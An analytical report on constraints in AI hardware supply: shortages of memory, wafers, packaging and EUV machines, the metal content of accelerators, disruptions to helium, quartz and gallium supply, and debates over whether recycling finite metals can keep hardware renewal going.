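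The change has raised prices for buyers of ordinary memory. The market researcher IDC reports that DRAM prices have doubled or tripled and that prices of solid-state drives for businesses have risen by 50% to 100%. *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (Wang, 2026) reports that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in June that PC makers might cope with the shortage by using fewer memory chips and downgrading their machines. *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, warns that the shortage would ease slowly even if memory makers rebuilt capacity for consumer electronics. It also cites reports of hoarding by both street traders and major manufacturers.

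Most forecasters expect the shortage to last through 2027. Memory factories now under construction will bring little relief before the end of that year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) cites reports that large customers have offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the lithography machines. Memory is also the largest part of an accelerator's manufacturing cost. Epoch AI estimates that its share of component spending rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while logic stayed at 13% to 14%.

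### Wafers and packaging tighten

TSMC has also been short of capacity all year. According to Wang, Wei said in June that customers wanted more than the company could supply and that "restrictions are everywhere" in the supply chain. In October, Wei said the gap was still large and that it was impossible to tell whether it would widen or narrow because customers kept raising their requests (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

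TSMC is adding wafer capacity by converting equipment from 5-nanometre to 3-nanometre production, getting more wafers out of its existing factories, and building new ones. 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, reports that nearly 25 construction projects are under way worldwide, and that TSMC has added another 3-nanometre factory to its plans, with production due in the first half of 2028. Nvidia's next design, Rubin, uses the 3-nanometre generation, so AI chips will compete more directly with phone processors for capacity. Apple alone probably used more 3-nanometre wafers in 2025 than all four AI designers together.

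In July, on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth", although it had earlier seemed to be improving. He even welcomed a rival packaging method because it would let TSMC sell more wafers.

Slower growth in capacity may explain why packaging tightened again. Taking the middle of each range in the analysts' estimates that Epoch AI collected, TSMC could package about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 37,500 a year later and 70,000 at the end of 2025. Analysts expected about 100,000 by the end of 2026. Capacity grew 2.6-fold in 2024 and 1.9-fold in 2025, but would grow only 1.4-fold in 2026. If the computing power of new chips is to keep growing 2.5-fold a year at that rate of expansion, each packaged wafer has to carry about 1.75 times as much computing power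 as the year before.

Larger packages make this harder, because fewer of them fit on a wafer. TSMC now mass-produces packages of about 43 square centimetres, five times the largest area that a lithography machine can print at once. At most 16 could fit on a wafer by area alone, and fewer fit in practice because the wafer is round. TSMC is also developing packages 14 times the printable area, of which a wafer could hold no more than five. A larger package contains more computing power, so the loss is smaller than these counts suggest, but the number of accelerators still grows more slowly than the number of packaging wafers.

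It is hard to tell which of the three components is now scarcest. Prices suggest memory, since DRAM has at least doubled in price and Wei joked about envying a memory company's 86% gross margin, compared with about 68% at TSMC. But Wei also said that TSMC would not raise prices four- or fivefold, because its customers could not survive it. A shortage at TSMC therefore leads to unfilled orders more than to higher prices, so comparing prices makes logic look more plentiful than it is.

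### How many wafers a lithography machine supports

To increase their output of advanced wafers, factories need more lithography machines. The finest layers need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that print with it. In July ASML (2026) said it could make around 65 standard EUV machines in 2026. It planned to raise that capacity by 30% in 2027, to about 85, and was studying a further 30% increase for 2028, to about 110. StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a summary of ASML's investor call, puts the 2026 figure more than 45% above the number shipped in 2025.

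Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that by October ASML expected to fall short of demand in both years and was looking for ways to go beyond the 30% increase planned for 2028. Some customers had asked about orders for 2029 and even 2030. ASML also sells upgrades that let existing machines process more wafers, and its sales of upgrades and servicing reached €3.3 billion in the third quarter.

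The number of wafers one EUV machine can support depends on its speed and how many EUV exposures each wafer needs. ASML rates its current model at about 220 wafers an hour, or 1.9 million a year if it never stopped. Maintenance and slower exposures reduce that. If the machine averages 60% of its rated speed over the year, it makes about 1.16 million exposures. A 3-nanometre wafer needs roughly 20 EUV exposures, so one machine supports about 58,000 finished wafers a year, or 4,800 a month. The 60% and the 20 exposures are both rough assumptions, and plausible alternatives give 40,000 to 70,000 wafers a year.

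AI accelerators use far fewer wafers than this. Epoch AI's figures imply that the four designers used about 400,000 advanced logic wafers in 2025. Seven EUV machines could have processed all of them. Fewer would probably have been enough, because most of the wafers were of the 5-nanometre generation and needed fewer EUV exposures. Machines also stay in service for many years, so each year's deliveries add to wafer capacity even if ASML's output does not grow.

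Fast growth would use up this margin within a few years. If AI's use of wafers grew 2.5-fold a year from 2025, it would rise by about 3.75 million wafers in 2028. That increase would require about 65 new machines, well over half of the 110 or so that ASML might make that year. If it grew 1.6-fold a year, in line with the rough estimate for the number of chips, the increase in 2028 would require only about 11 machines. Memory and processors for phones and servers also need EUV machines. StatementDog reports that ASML expected sales of equipment for memory production to grow more than 75% in 2026, compared with more than 25% for advanced logic.

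ASML also has to wait for its suppliers. Wang reports that TSMC was short of chipmaking equipment in June, and that the equipment makers blamed component shortages. A month later, TSMC's finance chief said the company foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion because it plans with equipment makers well in advance. TSMC may be right about its own orders even if ASML cannot supply the whole industry, since a machine that goes to TSMC is unavailable to Samsung, Intel or a memory maker.

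### Whether AI can outbid other buyers

One reply to all this is that AI companies have more money than phone companies, so they can simply buy the capacity that others now use. For logic, there is something in it. If the four designers used 12% of advanced wafers in 2025, taking all the rest would increase their supply 8.3-fold. The number of years this would last is

ln(1/s) / ln(g),

where s is AI's share at the start and g is the yearly growth in the number of wafers it needs. At 2.5-fold growth, the answer is 2.3 years from 2025, so the wafers would run out early in 2028. A starting share of 10% would add only a few months.

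Diversion could last longer because AI's need for wafers grows more slowly than its computing power as chips improve, and because the supply of wafers is also growing. The table below shows how many years diversion could last from 2025, with total supply either fixed or growing by an illustrative 30% a year.

| Yearly growth in wafers AI needs | Supply fixed | Supply grows 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
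| 2.5-fold | 2.3 years | 3.2 years |
| 1.6-fold | 4.5 years | 10.2 years |

The true rate probably lies between the two rows, since newer packages contain more silicon. Supply may also grow faster than 30%. Epoch AI's figures imply a rise of about 50% between 2024 and 2025, although some of that could reflect higher prices, which would appear as extra wafers under this method.

In practice AI companies could not take all of the remaining 88%, because much of it goes into server processors and networking chips that AI data centres also need. Wei says that AI agents have increased demand for ordinary processors, and that TSMC is working with customers to balance its wafers between these and AI chips. Wccftech's *TSMC Is Pouring $56 Billion Into New Fabs* quotes TSMC as saying that it does not "play favorites" among customers when capacity is tight. TSMC may not keep to this when one group of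 customers pays much more. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, while smartphones brought in 21%.

Outbidding other buyers would achieve much less in memory than in logic. The four designers already get about 90% of HBM, so taking the rest would cover about six weeks of growth at 2.5-fold a year. AI companies can also outbid buyers of ordinary DRAM, which leads manufacturers to convert more lines to HBM. This is how the shortage reached phones and PCs. If data centres already take 70% of all memory, the remaining 30% would allow at most 1.4-fold growth, or less than five months' worth. If they take only half, diversion could last no more than about nine months. Both periods are shortened further because HBM takes more silicon per gigabyte than ordinary DRAM. Diverting supply could therefore sustain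 the growth of logic for several years, but the industry needs new memory factories almost at once.

### Why suppliers expand cautiously

Suppliers are not building much faster, despite strong demand, because they remember the last time they had too much capacity. The memory industry entered 2023 with a glut, and in the first quarter it held 31 weeks of inventory, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider®*. A new memory factory costs $15 billion to $20 billion, according to CSIS, and the owner bears most of that cost whether or not anyone buys the chips. The factory also takes years to build, so a company has to commit the money long before it knows what demand will be. Ben Bajarin, an analyst quoted in Tom's Hardware's *A deeper look at the tightened chipmaking supply chain*, says the industry is used to booms and busts and that "everybody's very concerned about overcapacity".

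Customers' forecasts are a poor guide to how much capacity to build, because each customer assumes it will beat its rivals. If three AI companies each expect to take half of the same market, a supplier that builds for all three will build too much. Wei said of such forecasts that "all the truth together is not a truth". TSMC therefore discounts what its customers ask for, and checks the progress of their data centres to make sure its chips will not sit in storage. In July it raised its 2026 capital budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion. In October it raised its forecast of sales growth for the year to 44% but left the budget unchanged, as Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports. ASML faces the same problem one step further back in the supply chain. Nordqvist (2026), in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion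 quarter*, points out that interest in a machine for 2030 does not guarantee a sale, and that ASML has to commit resources before it knows whether the orders will come.

Rapid growth makes the risk of overbuilding unusually large. A supplier that builds for another year of 2.5-fold growth will have 60% of its capacity idle if orders stay level. If AI companies decided that they had enough computing power and ordered only replacements, orders would at first drop by about 99%, because replacements take only about 1% of production if chips last five years. Orders would recover over the following years as the large recent batches wore out, but few suppliers could wait that long.

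Memory makers also profit from caution. IDC (2026) attributes the memory shortage partly to deliberate "supply discipline", in which the main producers put profitability ahead of volume. Outsiders cannot easily tell prudence from a wish to keep prices high, since both lead a company to build less than its customers want. If customers do pay for SK Hynix's new lines, they will take on much of the financial risk, and fear of a glut will be a weaker reason to hold back. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) raises overcapacity as a possible result of the present shortage. Customer funding would not remove that danger, but AI companies and their lenders would bear more of the loss.

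## Materials in AI hardware: amounts, purity and supply failures

New factories can ease the shortages of memory, packaging and wafers only if they get the materials they need. AI processors use such a small share of the world's metal that mining does not limit their production today. The greater risk comes from a few specialised inputs that factories use in small amounts and can buy from only a handful of suppliers.

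### What an A100 contains

In *From FLOPs to Footprints*, Falk, Corrêa and colleagues (2025) measured the elements in a whole Nvidia A100 card, including the circuit board, the current regulators and the heat sink that cools the chip. They took the card apart, heated the pieces to 500°C to drive off the plastic, ground the rest to a fine powder and dissolved small samples in hot acid. They then fed the solutions into a plasma, in which each element gives off light at its own wavelengths, and calculated the amount of each element from the brightness of its light.

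One AI card contained 32 elements, with a total mass of about 1.5 kg. Copper made up 91% of the mass (1,374 grams), followed by iron (46 grams), tin (20), silicon (13) and nickel (11). The card contained only about half a gram of silver and 0.04 grams of gold. About 95% of the copper was in the heat sink, while the package containing the processor and memory accounted for only about 13 grams. Most of the metal in an AI card therefore removes heat, and a designer could replace some of it with aluminium, though the card would cool less well.

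Falk and colleagues class 93% of the card's mass as toxic, but almost 99% of that toxic mass is copper, which they include because mining and disposing of it can cause harm.

### How many GPUs a training run uses up

To attribute metal to a particular AI model, Falk and colleagues calculate how many GPU lifetimes its training consumes:

N = C / (R · U · L)

Here C is the training computation in FLOP, R is the most FLOP one GPU could perform in a year, U is utilisation (the share of that peak that the training achieves), and L is the service life in years. An A100 can perform 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so R is about 9.84 × 10²¹. OpenAI has not disclosed how much computation GPT-4 took, and the study assumes 1.73 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With the 35% utilisation reported for GPT-4 and a three-year life, the result is

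N = 1.73 × 10²⁵ / (9.84 × 10²¹ × 0.35 × 3) ≈ 1,675 GPUs,

which contain about 2.3 tonnes of copper.

The study's main estimates range from 8,800 GPUs, at 20% utilisation and a one-year life, to 1,174, at 50% utilisation and a three-year life. Its headline saving of up to 93% requires 60% utilisation and a five-year life, which would reduce the number to 587. At 60% utilisation and a three-year life, the saving would be about 89%.

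These numbers are shares of GPU lifetimes, not the number of machines in the data centre. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days, after which the GPUs could do other work. If each lasts two years, the run used up about 13% of their lives, equivalent to roughly 3,250 whole GPUs. That is about 30% more than the formula gives for 35% utilisation and a two-year life, a reasonable match given how uncertain the inputs are. The uncertainty about GPT-4 is much larger, because the study lists five possible designs and the computation they imply varies 26-fold.

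The assumed service lives are probably too short, because Falk and colleagues base them partly on the Llama 3 interruptions and the unverified Alphabet quotation. A six-year life would halve the result of the worked example to about 840 GPUs. But the calculation leaves out servers, networking, cooling equipment and manufacturing waste, so the total amount of metal is considerably larger.

### Whether newer cards need more metal

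Making newer graphics cards produces more emissions, but the evidence on their metal content is weak. *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production* (Morand, Névéol and Ligozat, 2026) estimates the impact of making 174 Nvidia workstation cards released since 2013. Production emissions rose from around 50 kg of CO₂-equivalent per card to around 200 kg for recent models. Metal depletion, which weights each metal by its rarity relative to antimony, stayed roughly flat.

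The flat trend is largely a product of the model, which adds an amount for the area of the processor, an amount for the memory, and a fixed amount for everything else, including the heat sink and circuit board. For the A100, the fixed amount accounts for 6.050 of the 6.054 grams of antimony-equivalent. The model uses the same fixed amount for every other card, so it could show almost no change. An earlier French study of six of the cards found values from about 2.5 grams for a small L4 to 6 grams for the A100, which suggests that metal use depends on the size of the card.

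The rise in emissions is probably real, though perhaps smaller than fourfold. Morand and colleagues estimate emissions of 225 kg for an H100, whereas Nvidia's figures imply 164 kg. Most of the difference comes from memory, because their model keeps the amount of data stored per square centimetre of memory chip at its 2015–2021 average.

### Metal demand against mine output

Nvidia sold more than a million AI cards in each quarter of 2025, according to the Epoch AI data that Morand and colleagues use. If each card contained as much copper as an A100, four million cards a year would need about 5,500 tonnes, or about 0.02% of the roughly 23 million tonnes that mines produce worldwide each year.

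The five largest AI chip designers had shipped about 20 million chips in total by late 2025. The table below uses a deliberately high figure of 20 million cards a year, to allow for other designers and for growth since then. Mine output figures are approximate.

| Metal | Grams per A100 | Tonnes for 20 million cards | World mine output, tonnes a year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 1,374 | 27,500 | 23 million | 0.12% |
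| Tin | 20.3 | 410 | 300,000 | 0.14% |
| Silver | 0.55 | 11 | 25,000 | 0.04% |
| Palladium | 0.20 | 4 | 200 | 2% |

Palladium stands out because so little of it is mined. Most of it goes into catalytic converters for petrol cars, so electronics makers could buy more by diverting supply from the car industry. Newer accelerators are larger than the A100 and may contain more metal, but even five times as much copper per card would bring the total to only 0.6% of copper mine output.

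Most of the copper in AI infrastructure is in the buildings' power cables, busbars, transformers and cooling systems. *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (Van de Graaf, 2025) cites International Energy Agency (IEA) projections that data centres will need more than 500,000 tonnes of copper a year by 2030. That is about 18 times the amount in 20 million cards, and up to 2% of world demand. A very large campus can contain nearly as much copper as a medium-sized mine produces in a year.

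Power stations and grids also need copper to supply these data centres, mainly in generators, transformers and underground cables. Overhead transmission lines use mostly aluminium. If the power supply needed as much copper as the data centres themselves, the two together would account for around 4% of world demand. That could raise prices and delay some projects, but it is far from enough to halt construction. The projection is uncertain because published forecasts of data centres' electricity use in 2030 differ by a factor of nearly seven.

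### Why small quantities can stop production

A chemical analysis of a finished card misses many of the materials that chipmaking depends on. Helium, neon and photoresist, the light-sensitive film on a wafer, are used in the factory and leave little or no trace in the chip. Gallium, germanium and tungsten are also missing from Falk and colleagues' list, although one of their acid treatments was meant to reveal gallium. Chipmakers use tungsten hexafluoride gas to deposit tiny metal contacts, and Cao (2026) reported in July, in *AI specialty gas tightness drives China's best-performing A-Share in H1*, that specialty gas supplies were tight.

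Purity requirements can narrow supply even when the raw material is common. Silicon is among the most abundant elements in the Earth's crust, but chipmakers need it with almost no foreign atoms. To make a wafer, manufacturers melt purified silicon in a quartz crucible and draw out a single crystal, so impurities in the quartz can spoil the silicon. Very few deposits yield quartz that is pure enough. Photoresist, most of which comes from a few Japanese companies, is hard to replace because each formula suits a particular manufacturing process. A factory has to test a substitute at length before relying on it.

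Gallium and germanium are by-products. Gallium comes mainly from refineries that turn bauxite into alumina for aluminium, and germanium mostly from zinc smelting and coal ash. The world uses less than 1,000 tonnes of gallium a year. Even at the record price of $1,850 a kilogram, that would be worth under $2 billion, far less than the aluminium is worth. A high gallium price therefore gives miners little reason to dig more bauxite. Refineries can respond by installing equipment to extract the gallium they now discard, but this takes years. Helium is also a by-product of natural gas production, so a stoppage at a gas plant can cut off helium even when demand for it is strong.

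Refining can also be much more concentrated than mining. Van de Graaf reports that China refines 80% to 90% of the world's silicon, gallium and rare earths, though rare earths matter more for robot motors than for processors. Ore in other countries does not help a chipmaker until someone builds a refinery there. A country can also depend heavily on one supplier. South Korea gets 90% of its imported bromine, which chipmakers use in forming circuits, from Israel, according to EMSNow's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock*.

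All of these limit how fast materials can be supplied. The damage from a stoppage depends on whether stocks, recycling or other suppliers can fill the gap until production recovers.

### Quartz from Spruce Pine, 2024

In late September 2024, flooding from Hurricane Helene stopped production at both companies that mine high-purity quartz around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Estimates of the area's share of world supply generally range from 70% to 90%. Sibelco, the larger producer, restarted after about two weeks, and The Quartz Corp also resumed production that autumn.

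The stoppage caused no general shortage of wafers, because the quartz companies and their customers had stocks. High-purity quartz sells mostly under private contracts, so no public price shows how tight supply became. The stoppage was also too short to test recycling or substitutes. Manufacturers can make synthetic quartz, but it costs more, and how quickly they could produce enough of it remains untested.

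### Helium during the war on Iran, 2026

The helium shortage has lasted much longer. Iran struck Ras Laffan, Qatar's main gas complex, on 28 February 2026, and on 2 March QatarEnergy declared that it could not meet its contracts, according to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz also blocked exports. Together these events removed about 30% of the world's helium supply.

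Chipmakers use helium to carry heat away from wafers during manufacturing, and those in East Asia were unusually exposed to the loss of supplies from Qatar. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Taiwan's chipmakers bought nearly 88% of their imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier. South Korea got about 65% of its helium imports from Qatar (TrendForce, 2026). In March, *Iran war cut off helium from Qatar* (Chan, 2026) warned that shortages would begin to be felt within a few weeks.

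The Middle East helium supply shock did not stop the chip industry. Spot prices for helium rose by 40% to 100% within weeks and had tripled by October, according to CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026). But Petroni and Orru, in *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*, found in June that TSMC expected no significant impact and that the European chipmakers Infineon and STMicroelectronics had seen none. In November, a chemist interviewed for Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) still had not heard of any plant closures.

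The size of the helium market helps to explain this. Edison Group's *The Iran war may have triggered the next global supply shock* puts annual demand at about 170 million cubic metres and supply before the war at 184 million. Losing 30% of that supply would leave 129 million, about a quarter less than demand. Chip companies use about a quarter of all helium (some 43 million cubic metres), so they could keep their full supply if everyone else cut back by a third. Andrei Quinn-Barabanov, an analyst at Moody's, told Petroni and Orru that chipmakers' profit margins let them outbid nearly all other users.

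Helium stocks gave suppliers time to reorganise. Liquid helium escapes from its containers, and Edison Group says it keeps for only 35 to 48 days, so large reserves have to be underground. In 2025, the industrial-gas company Linde opened a salt cavern in Texas with room for more than 3 billion cubic feet (85 million cubic metres), which if full could supply the world's chip companies for about two years. The amount it holds is not public, but Quinn-Barabanov said that existing caverns held more than the chip industry uses in a year. South Korea also had enough helium to last until at least June, according to Axios' *Iran war deflates critical helium production supplies* (2026), while shippers moved containers to other sources. By July, the United States had become the leading source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, as Wang reported in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea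 and Japan* (2026).

Recycling reduced how much helium some factories had to buy. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider®–The Iran War's Helium disconnect update* reports that TSMC recovers 80% to 90% of its helium, so it buys only 10% to 20% of what it uses. If Qatar had supplied 88% of those purchases, losing that supply would have left TSMC short of 9% to 18% of the helium it uses. Stocks and American suppliers could fill that gap more easily than if TSMC did no recycling. Other companies had less protection. Samsung's *Using Recycled Materials* says that its recovery system covered just one production line as of 2025.

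South Korean chipmakers began recycling neon after Russia's invasion of Ukraine disrupted supplies in 2022. The lasers in many lithography machines contain neon but do not consume it. SK hynix says it recovers 72.7% of its neon and hopes to reach 77%, and KED Global reports Samsung planned to meet 75% of its lithography needs with recycled gas. At SK hynix's present rate, each litre of purchased neon is used almost four times on average.

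Substitution helped very little when helium was short. Moses Chan, a physicist at Penn State University, told Marketplace that neon could do the same job but might cost 10,000 times as much. Factories can redesign equipment to use less helium, but not during a shortage.

The helium shortage has lasted longer than many people hoped. Qatar was preparing to resume gas shipments in June, but S&P Global found that no gas tankers had passed through the Strait of Hormuz for 11 days up to 23 July. Russia restricted helium exports in April, and China announced a temporary ban on 10 July. Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears of a prolonged Middle East*, took the ban as a sign that Beijing did not expect a quick recovery. In October the United States added helium to its list of critical materials, which makes more federal financing available to producers. St. John (2026),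 in *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*, notes that the country had completed the sale of its federal helium system only two years earlier. By November, about 30% of world helium supply was still missing.

Chipmakers cannot always secure supplies by outbidding other buyers. Polar Semiconductor, an American manufacturer, says that one of its three suppliers has rationed deliveries. The reserves stored in caverns will also run out if companies keep drawing on them. A second large stoppage, for example in the United States, would be much harder to absorb while Qatar's exports remain blocked.

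### Gallium and germanium since 2023

China has controlled exports of gallium and germanium for more than three years, and the response has depended less on stocks. China produces 99% of the world's refined gallium and nearly 60% of its refined germanium, according to *China lifts export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony to US*. It began requiring export licences for both metals in August 2023. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs' *China's mineral export restrictions* (2025) concludes that China was mainly responding to American restrictions on chips and advanced computing. In December 2024, China banned exports of both metals, along with antimony, to the United States.

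China suspended the ban in November 2025 as part of a trade truce, but Hart and Funaiole, in *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem*, found that its exports of unprocessed gallium to all countries fell 94% in 2025 and had not recovered by spring 2026. The price outside China reached a record $1,850 a kilogram in April, more than three times its level at the start of 2025, while the price inside China held steady. This suggests that export controls caused the shortage abroad, since a lack of gallium would have raised prices in China too.

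American buyers relied largely on recycled gallium. Total US imports rose sharply in 2025, mostly from countries such as Germany, Japan and South Korea that recover gallium from factory scrap but do not produce it from ore. This recycling depends on earlier deliveries from China. Neo Performance Materials, the main supplier in North America, says a lack of scrap now limits its growth.

Stockpiling can worsen a shortage that has already begun. The United States has started a $12 billion stockpile of strategic minerals, but Hart and Funaiole warn that large government purchases would push prices up further. Civilian gallium users also compete with the military, which needs about 77 kg of the metal for each THAAD missile-defence battery.

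The gallium shortage does not seem to have slowed AI chip production. Sales of AI chips kept growing while the controls were in force, and chipmakers blamed other shortages for their delays. Gallium matters more for the equipment around the processors, particularly the efficient power electronics that supply them. Van de Graaf cites an IEA projection that data centres could account for more than a tenth of gallium demand by 2030. Silicon devices can do much of the same work but waste more energy, so a lack of gallium would probably make data centres less efficient before it stopped their construction.

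The US Geological Survey estimated that a full ban on both metals could cost the American economy $3.4 billion, about half of it in the semiconductor sector. Actual losses may differ because the estimate is for a complete ban, and some metal still reaches American buyers through recyclers and smugglers.

On 24 November 2026, China extended the suspension of the ban until 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Analysts quoted in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) said the new date roughly matches the end of the current trade truce. The ban on sales to American military users remains in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Hart and Funaiole expect new gallium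 plants outside China to reach full output no earlier than mid-2027. If China lets the suspension lapse in January, American buyers will therefore have to manage for at least several months without the plants' full output.

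## The argument that finite metals will end hardware renewal

AI processors use a tiny share of the world's metal each year, but even small losses could eventually use up a finite supply. Halloy, Chatzimpiros and colleagues (2025), in *The Physics of Sustainability*, argue that industry cannot go on making technologies from purified metals indefinitely. Their main example is industrial farming, and they give digital hardware only a few sentences, alongside electric cars and solar panels. But their argument is about industry in general, so if they are right, their conclusion also applies to AI processors and robots.

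### The premises

The argument starts from the fact that Earth receives abundant energy from space but very little matter. Sunlight reaches the top of the atmosphere at about 10¹⁷ watts, whereas meteorites bring in only about a kilogram of matter per second. Industry therefore has to rely on the atoms already on Earth.

The next premise is that metal ores are finite. A rich copper deposit forms over geological time, but miners can empty it in decades.

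Recycling could make up for the finite supply of metals only if it recovered everything, and Halloy and colleagues argue that the laws of thermodynamics rule this out. They put the recycling rate for metals in the European Union at 24%. Manufacturers also mix metals in ways that are hard to undo, and a single steel alloy can contain up to 20 elements.

Electronics make the problem worse because they age quickly and are hard to recycle. Purifying a kilogram of silicon for chips takes about 10¹⁰ joules, or 2,800 kilowatt-hours, and manufacturers do not design chips to be recycled. Each generation of hardware therefore needs newly mined metal, and since the ore is finite, renewal must eventually end.

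Halloy and colleagues use the term "zombie technologies" for systems that keep running and spreading although they cannot last. Such technologies have five features:

- They depend on finite energy sources, such as fossil fuels and uranium.
- They depend on finite materials, such as metal ores.
- They need power in a much more concentrated form than sunlight provides.
- They disrupt natural cycles, such as those of carbon and nitrogen, and exceed biological limits.
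- They age quickly, and little of their material returns to use.

### How far recycling stretches a kilogram

If recyclers recover a share r of the metal each time a product wears out, a kilogram of metal provides one kilogram of products the first time, r the second time, r² the third, and so on. The total is

1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r).

Multiplying this by the product's service life gives the total years of use per kilogram.

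| Share recovered each cycle | Times a kilogram serves | Years of use, 5-year life | Years of use, 10-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 1.3 | 6.6 | 13 |
| 90% | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

At 90% recovery and a five-year life, less than half of the original kilogram is left after 35 years, well before the total is complete. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) applies the same factor to pollution. In its model, recycling multiplies the level of activity at which waste overwhelms natural clean-up by 1/(1 − r), but removes that limit only if recovery is complete.

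The formula assumes that recyclers recover the same share every time, that the recovered metal is pure enough to use again, and that no new metal is mined. It also assumes that every generation of products needs the same amount of metal, which is unrealistic for processors. If each new generation needs only a fraction q of the metal to do the same computing, the series becomes 1 + r/q + (r/q)² + …, which has no finite sum when q is no larger than r. With 90% recovery, using 10% less metal in each generation would keep the amount of computing constant. Chips have improved much faster than that, but they cannot do so forever.

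The 24% figure is also a poor value for r. It comes from Eurostat's circular material use rate, which measures recycled material as a share of all the material an economy uses, not of what people discard. When use is growing, the share of use is much lower than the share of discards, because today's scrap comes from the smaller output of earlier years. If metal use grew 3% a year and products lasted 30 years, recyclers would have to recover 58% of discarded metal to supply 24% of current use.

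Other recycling statistics make recovery look better than it is. According to *Copper*, a US Geological Survey (USGS) data sheet (Flanagan, 2026), scrap provides about 30% of the American copper supply. But roughly five-sixths of that scrap consists of factory offcuts. Only 160,000 tonnes came from discarded products in 2025, compared with total consumption of about 2.2 million tonnes.

Copper should be easier to recycle from AI cards than from most electronics. Most of an A100's mass is a copper heat sink that a recycler can unscrew, whereas typical ore is only about 0.9% copper. The gold, tin and palladium are much more scattered. Recycling the silicon hardly matters. By Halloy and colleagues' figure, replacing the 13 grams in an A100 would take around 36 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which a modern AI chip uses in a day and a half. Chipmakers also waste a good deal of silicon, but its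 ore is so abundant that they can keep buying more.

### Does physics forbid complete recycling?

The claim that some metal must always be lost goes back to the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, who wrote *The Entropy Law and the Economic Process* (1971). Entropy is, roughly, a measure of how dispersed energy and matter are. The second law of thermodynamics states that it never decreases in an isolated system, one that exchanges neither energy nor matter with its surroundings. Georgescu-Roegen went further and held that concentrated matter inevitably disperses as people use it, just as a coin loses metal passing from hand to hand. On this view, no amount of energy would let an economy recycle everything. Some of his followers call his claim a fourth law of thermodynamics, and *The Material Entropy and the Fourth Law of Thermodynamics* (2023) uses it to compare fusion, solar and fission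 power.

Robert Ayres, a physicist who worked on the economics of resources, rejected this argument. Earth is not an isolated system, because it keeps receiving sunlight, so entropy can fall in one place as long as it rises elsewhere. Ayres (2005), in *On the Practical Limits to Substitution*, held that a scarce metal such as platinum can be recycled indefinitely given enough usable energy. The biosphere, which runs on diffuse sunlight, is a partial example. Ayres (1989), in *Industrial Metabolism*, described it as very nearly a perfect recycling system, but organisms do not recycle phosphorus completely and depend on fresh supplies from rock.

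Ayres (1999) found in *The second law, the fourth law, recycling and limits to growth* that a steady recycling economy would also need a large stockpile of idle material. Suppose industry loses 50,000 tonnes of a metal to dumps each year, and recyclers can recover 1% of the dumped metal annually. The dumps grow until they hold 5 million tonnes. Recovery then equals loss, and industry needs no new ore.

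A rough calculation supports Ayres on the physics. The least work needed to separate one mole of a substance from a large, ideal mixture is

W = R·T·ln(1/x),

where x is the share of atoms that belong to the substance, T is the temperature and R is the gas constant. For copper at room temperature, this is about 0.2 gigajoules a tonne from typical ore and 0.4 from average crustal rock, which is 150 times more dilute. Both figures leave out the energy needed to break chemical bonds. Real copper production takes 50 to 100 gigajoules a tonne, so the entropy of mixing accounts for very little of the cost.

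The practical difficulty is much greater. Copper ore contains grains of copper minerals that a mill can separate from the surrounding rock. In ordinary rock, the copper atoms are scattered singly inside the crystals of other minerals, and extracting a tonne of copper means processing at least 17,000 tonnes of rock. Ayres estimated that this would take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as mining ore. Geologists call this jump the mineralogical barrier. At 300 times the energy, producing as much copper as mines do today would use about as much energy as humanity now uses for everything. For lead, the energy required would increase about 40,000-fold.

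Halloy, Chatzimpiros and colleagues have moved closer to Ayres since *The Physics of Sustainability*. Their *Designing sustainability under Earth-system rate constraints* (2026) argues that recovering pure materials from waste is "not impossible, but intrinsically rate-limited", and that industry disperses metals faster than anyone could recover them using renewable energy. This changes the argument from a limit on quantity to a limit on rate. The fields it names as potentially unsustainable include digital infrastructure, if it needs ever more material or constant replacement.

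This argument is more defensible but hard to test. Halloy and colleagues do not estimate how fast recovery could go, and they describe the boundaries of a sustainable economy as uncertain and largely unexplored. By their figures, humanity uses around 10¹³ watts, a ten-thousandth of the incoming sunlight. The shortage would have to be in the land, equipment and labour needed to collect solar energy and sort waste, and these can expand to some extent.

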